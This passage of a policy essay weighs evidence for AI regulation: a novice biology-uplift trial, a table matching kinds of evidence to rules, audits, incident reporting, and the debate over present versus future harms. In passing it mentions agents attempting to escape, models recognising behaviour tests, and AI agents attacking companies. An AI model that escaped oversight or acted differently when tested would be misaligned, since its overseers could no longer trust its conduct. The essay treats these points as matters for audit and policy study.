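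In biology, the gap between a test score and a real ability can be much wider. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Such models did well on written biology tests, but they did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and its models are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

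### Which evidence serves which rules

In this table, "strong" means the evidence can settle a central question under the rule, "partial" means it needs support from another source, and "none" means it does not help.

| Evidence | Rules on immediate harms | Rules on longer-term risks |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Strong: they isolate the effect of a name or other feature | None: unequal treatment is a separate question from dangerous ability |
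| Fairness ratios | Partial: they ignore who was qualified | None: they compare groups, not levels of danger |
| Scripted tests of a product | Partial: they count bad replies, not injuries | Partial: one bad reply can expose a broken safeguard |
| Usage data | Strong: they supply the exposure, if error rates are known | Partial: they can reveal attempted misuse, but rare cases are easy to miss |
| Surveys and population statistics | Partial: they reach unreported victims but seldom establish cause | None: there are no victims to count yet |
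| Incident reports | Partial: they document cases, not rates | Partial: small failures can warn of larger ones |
| Near misses | Partial: they reveal hazards before an injury | Partial: they show that controls failed, not how close disaster was |
| Capability tests | None: the ability to do harm is not a harm | Strong: a success proves the ability, though a failure does not disprove it |
| Behaviour tests | Partial: conduct in a test may differ from conduct in use | Partial: the model may recognise the test |
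| Inspection of records and safeguards | Strong: it can show what the company knew and did | Strong: it can show whether promised precautions exist |

Some evidence about immediate harms does not help assess longer-term risks, and the reverse is also true. New York's impact ratio compares rates between groups, so a chatbot that refuses requests for weapons instructions equally often from men and women has a ratio of 1.0, whether it refuses 99 percent of them or 1 percent. Likewise, a model that shows no ability to help make bioweapons when tested could still rank women below equally qualified men.

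Incident reports can serve both kinds of rule if the forms ask for the right details. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national US database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could choose to report near misses. If the form also asked for the product version, the number of users and which safeguard failed, the same record would help people studying either chatbot injuries or loss of control. A biased hiring decision would still go unreported unless somebody tested for bias.

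The same access rights can serve audits of immediate harms and of longer-term risks. An auditor looking for bias and one looking for an agent's attempts to escape could read unredacted logs in the same secure room, so the company would not have to set one up twice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. They propose that audits together cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. An individual audit could concentrate on one area. None of the four categories names discrimination, so a regulator who adopted the plan would need to add it.

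Some of an auditor's training also applies in both fields, since both require drawing random samples, noticing when a company has selected the evidence, questioning staff and recording what the auditor could not see. But few people know both employment law and virology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their expertise through subcontracting or joint teams.

### The evidence dilemma

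Singer and colleagues define the evidence dilemma in their November 2026 report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder for AI because its abilities change faster than laws do. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of them a year later. The European Commission proposed its rules for high-risk AI in April 2021, and they will start to apply more than six and a half years later.

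A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. A rule is worth having if

$$p \times e \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of the harm without the rule, $e$ the share of that chance the rule would remove, $L$ the loss if the harm occurs and $C$ the yearly cost of the rule. Suppose a rule costs \$1 billion a year and would remove a fifth of the chance. If the loss is \$100 billion, the rule pays for itself when $p$ is above 5 percent. If the loss is \$5 trillion, it pays for itself when $p$ is above 0.1 percent. No available test can distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance, so for very large losses the evidence may never be good enough to settle the matter.

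Waiting for proof is most reasonable when the harm would be reversible and quick to notice. A government can stop using a biased fraud model and refund its victims, as the Netherlands is doing for students, but it cannot reverse an epidemic. Even an immediate harm may never be proven, though, if companies hold the logs and nobody is required to examine them.

### What to do first

Some researchers want regulators to put documented harms first. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly for fear of losing control of them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They considered speculation about powerful future AI a distraction and wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability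 and exploitative labour practices.

This view has the best supporting outcome data, including the hospital study and the Dutch welfare records. It describes severe risks as hypothetical, which is less persuasive now than in 2023 because AI agents have since attacked real companies.

Amodei favors acting on severe risks before they cause mass harm. He compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Anthropic was more cautious in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported third-party testing at the time but thought the right standards were not yet obvious and that developers and governments should work them out by trial. By June 2026 Amodei considered the risks "clearly here" and wanted binding rules. Costly tests could help Anthropic by burdening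 smaller rivals, although his plan would also let a regulator block Anthropic's own models. A regulator would face the harder problem of choosing a pass mark for tests like AISI's, even though it takes many inferences to get from a score to the risk.

A middle position is for lawmakers to require evidence from companies now and decide on stricter rules later. After vetoing a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) shaped SB 53. The report argues that evidence should include forecasts and experience from other industries as well as observed harms, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It also cites tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking while the public debated whether the evidence was good enough.

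Singer and colleagues develop this approach, which they call "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The approach suits both kinds of rule, because a duty to disclose can cover both a chatbot's effect on teenagers and its skill at hacking. So far California has relied more on companies' disclosures than on checking them. SB 53 requires no independent audit, and the state's emergency office decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Two contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the emergency office.

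Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that governments should allow new technologies by default unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting rules can burden companies and produce information that is not very useful, and that reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part in a reporting scheme would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably.

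Thierer is right that some mandatory information is nearly useless. SB 243's referral counts are a good example, but that is because the law requires too little, leaving out the number of users. His default also works badly when only the company has the evidence needed to make a compelling case.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of this dispute is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it. The four camps disagree on how quickly models are gaining dangerous abilities and how well test scores predict real attacks. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models, or running AISI's simulation against human defenders, would help answer both questions.

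They also disagree on whether attention to future risks comes at the expense of present ones. The evidence is mixed. California passed laws on both within weeks of each other, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined the auditing bill, co-wrote Adam's Law. In Europe, the rules on high-risk uses were delayed while those on the most capable models stayed on schedule. The delay may reflect neglect of present harms, or the fact that the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late. Competition for skilled auditors is probably a more serious problem than competition for legislators' time, because a person who spends a year testing a model's hacking skills cannot spend that year checking welfare software.

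Xinhua reported that Newsom said he vetoed the bill in 2024 because it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. His objection depends partly on the factual question of whether size predicts danger. It also involves a choice of priorities. A government's view of whose losses to prevent first partly determines whether it thinks a small model that wrongly denies people benefits deserves as much scrutiny as a large one that might someday help with an attack.

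Suppose a city can afford only one of two programmes. One would certainly prevent 1,000 unfair job rejections a year, mostly among people who already face discrimination. The other has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack that would kill 50,000 people, so it would save 50 lives on average. People who accept these figures can still choose differently, because they disagree about how much certainty, fairness and the number of lives saved should count. Better capability tests could show that the chance is closer to one in 100 or one in 100,000, but they cannot show how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death.
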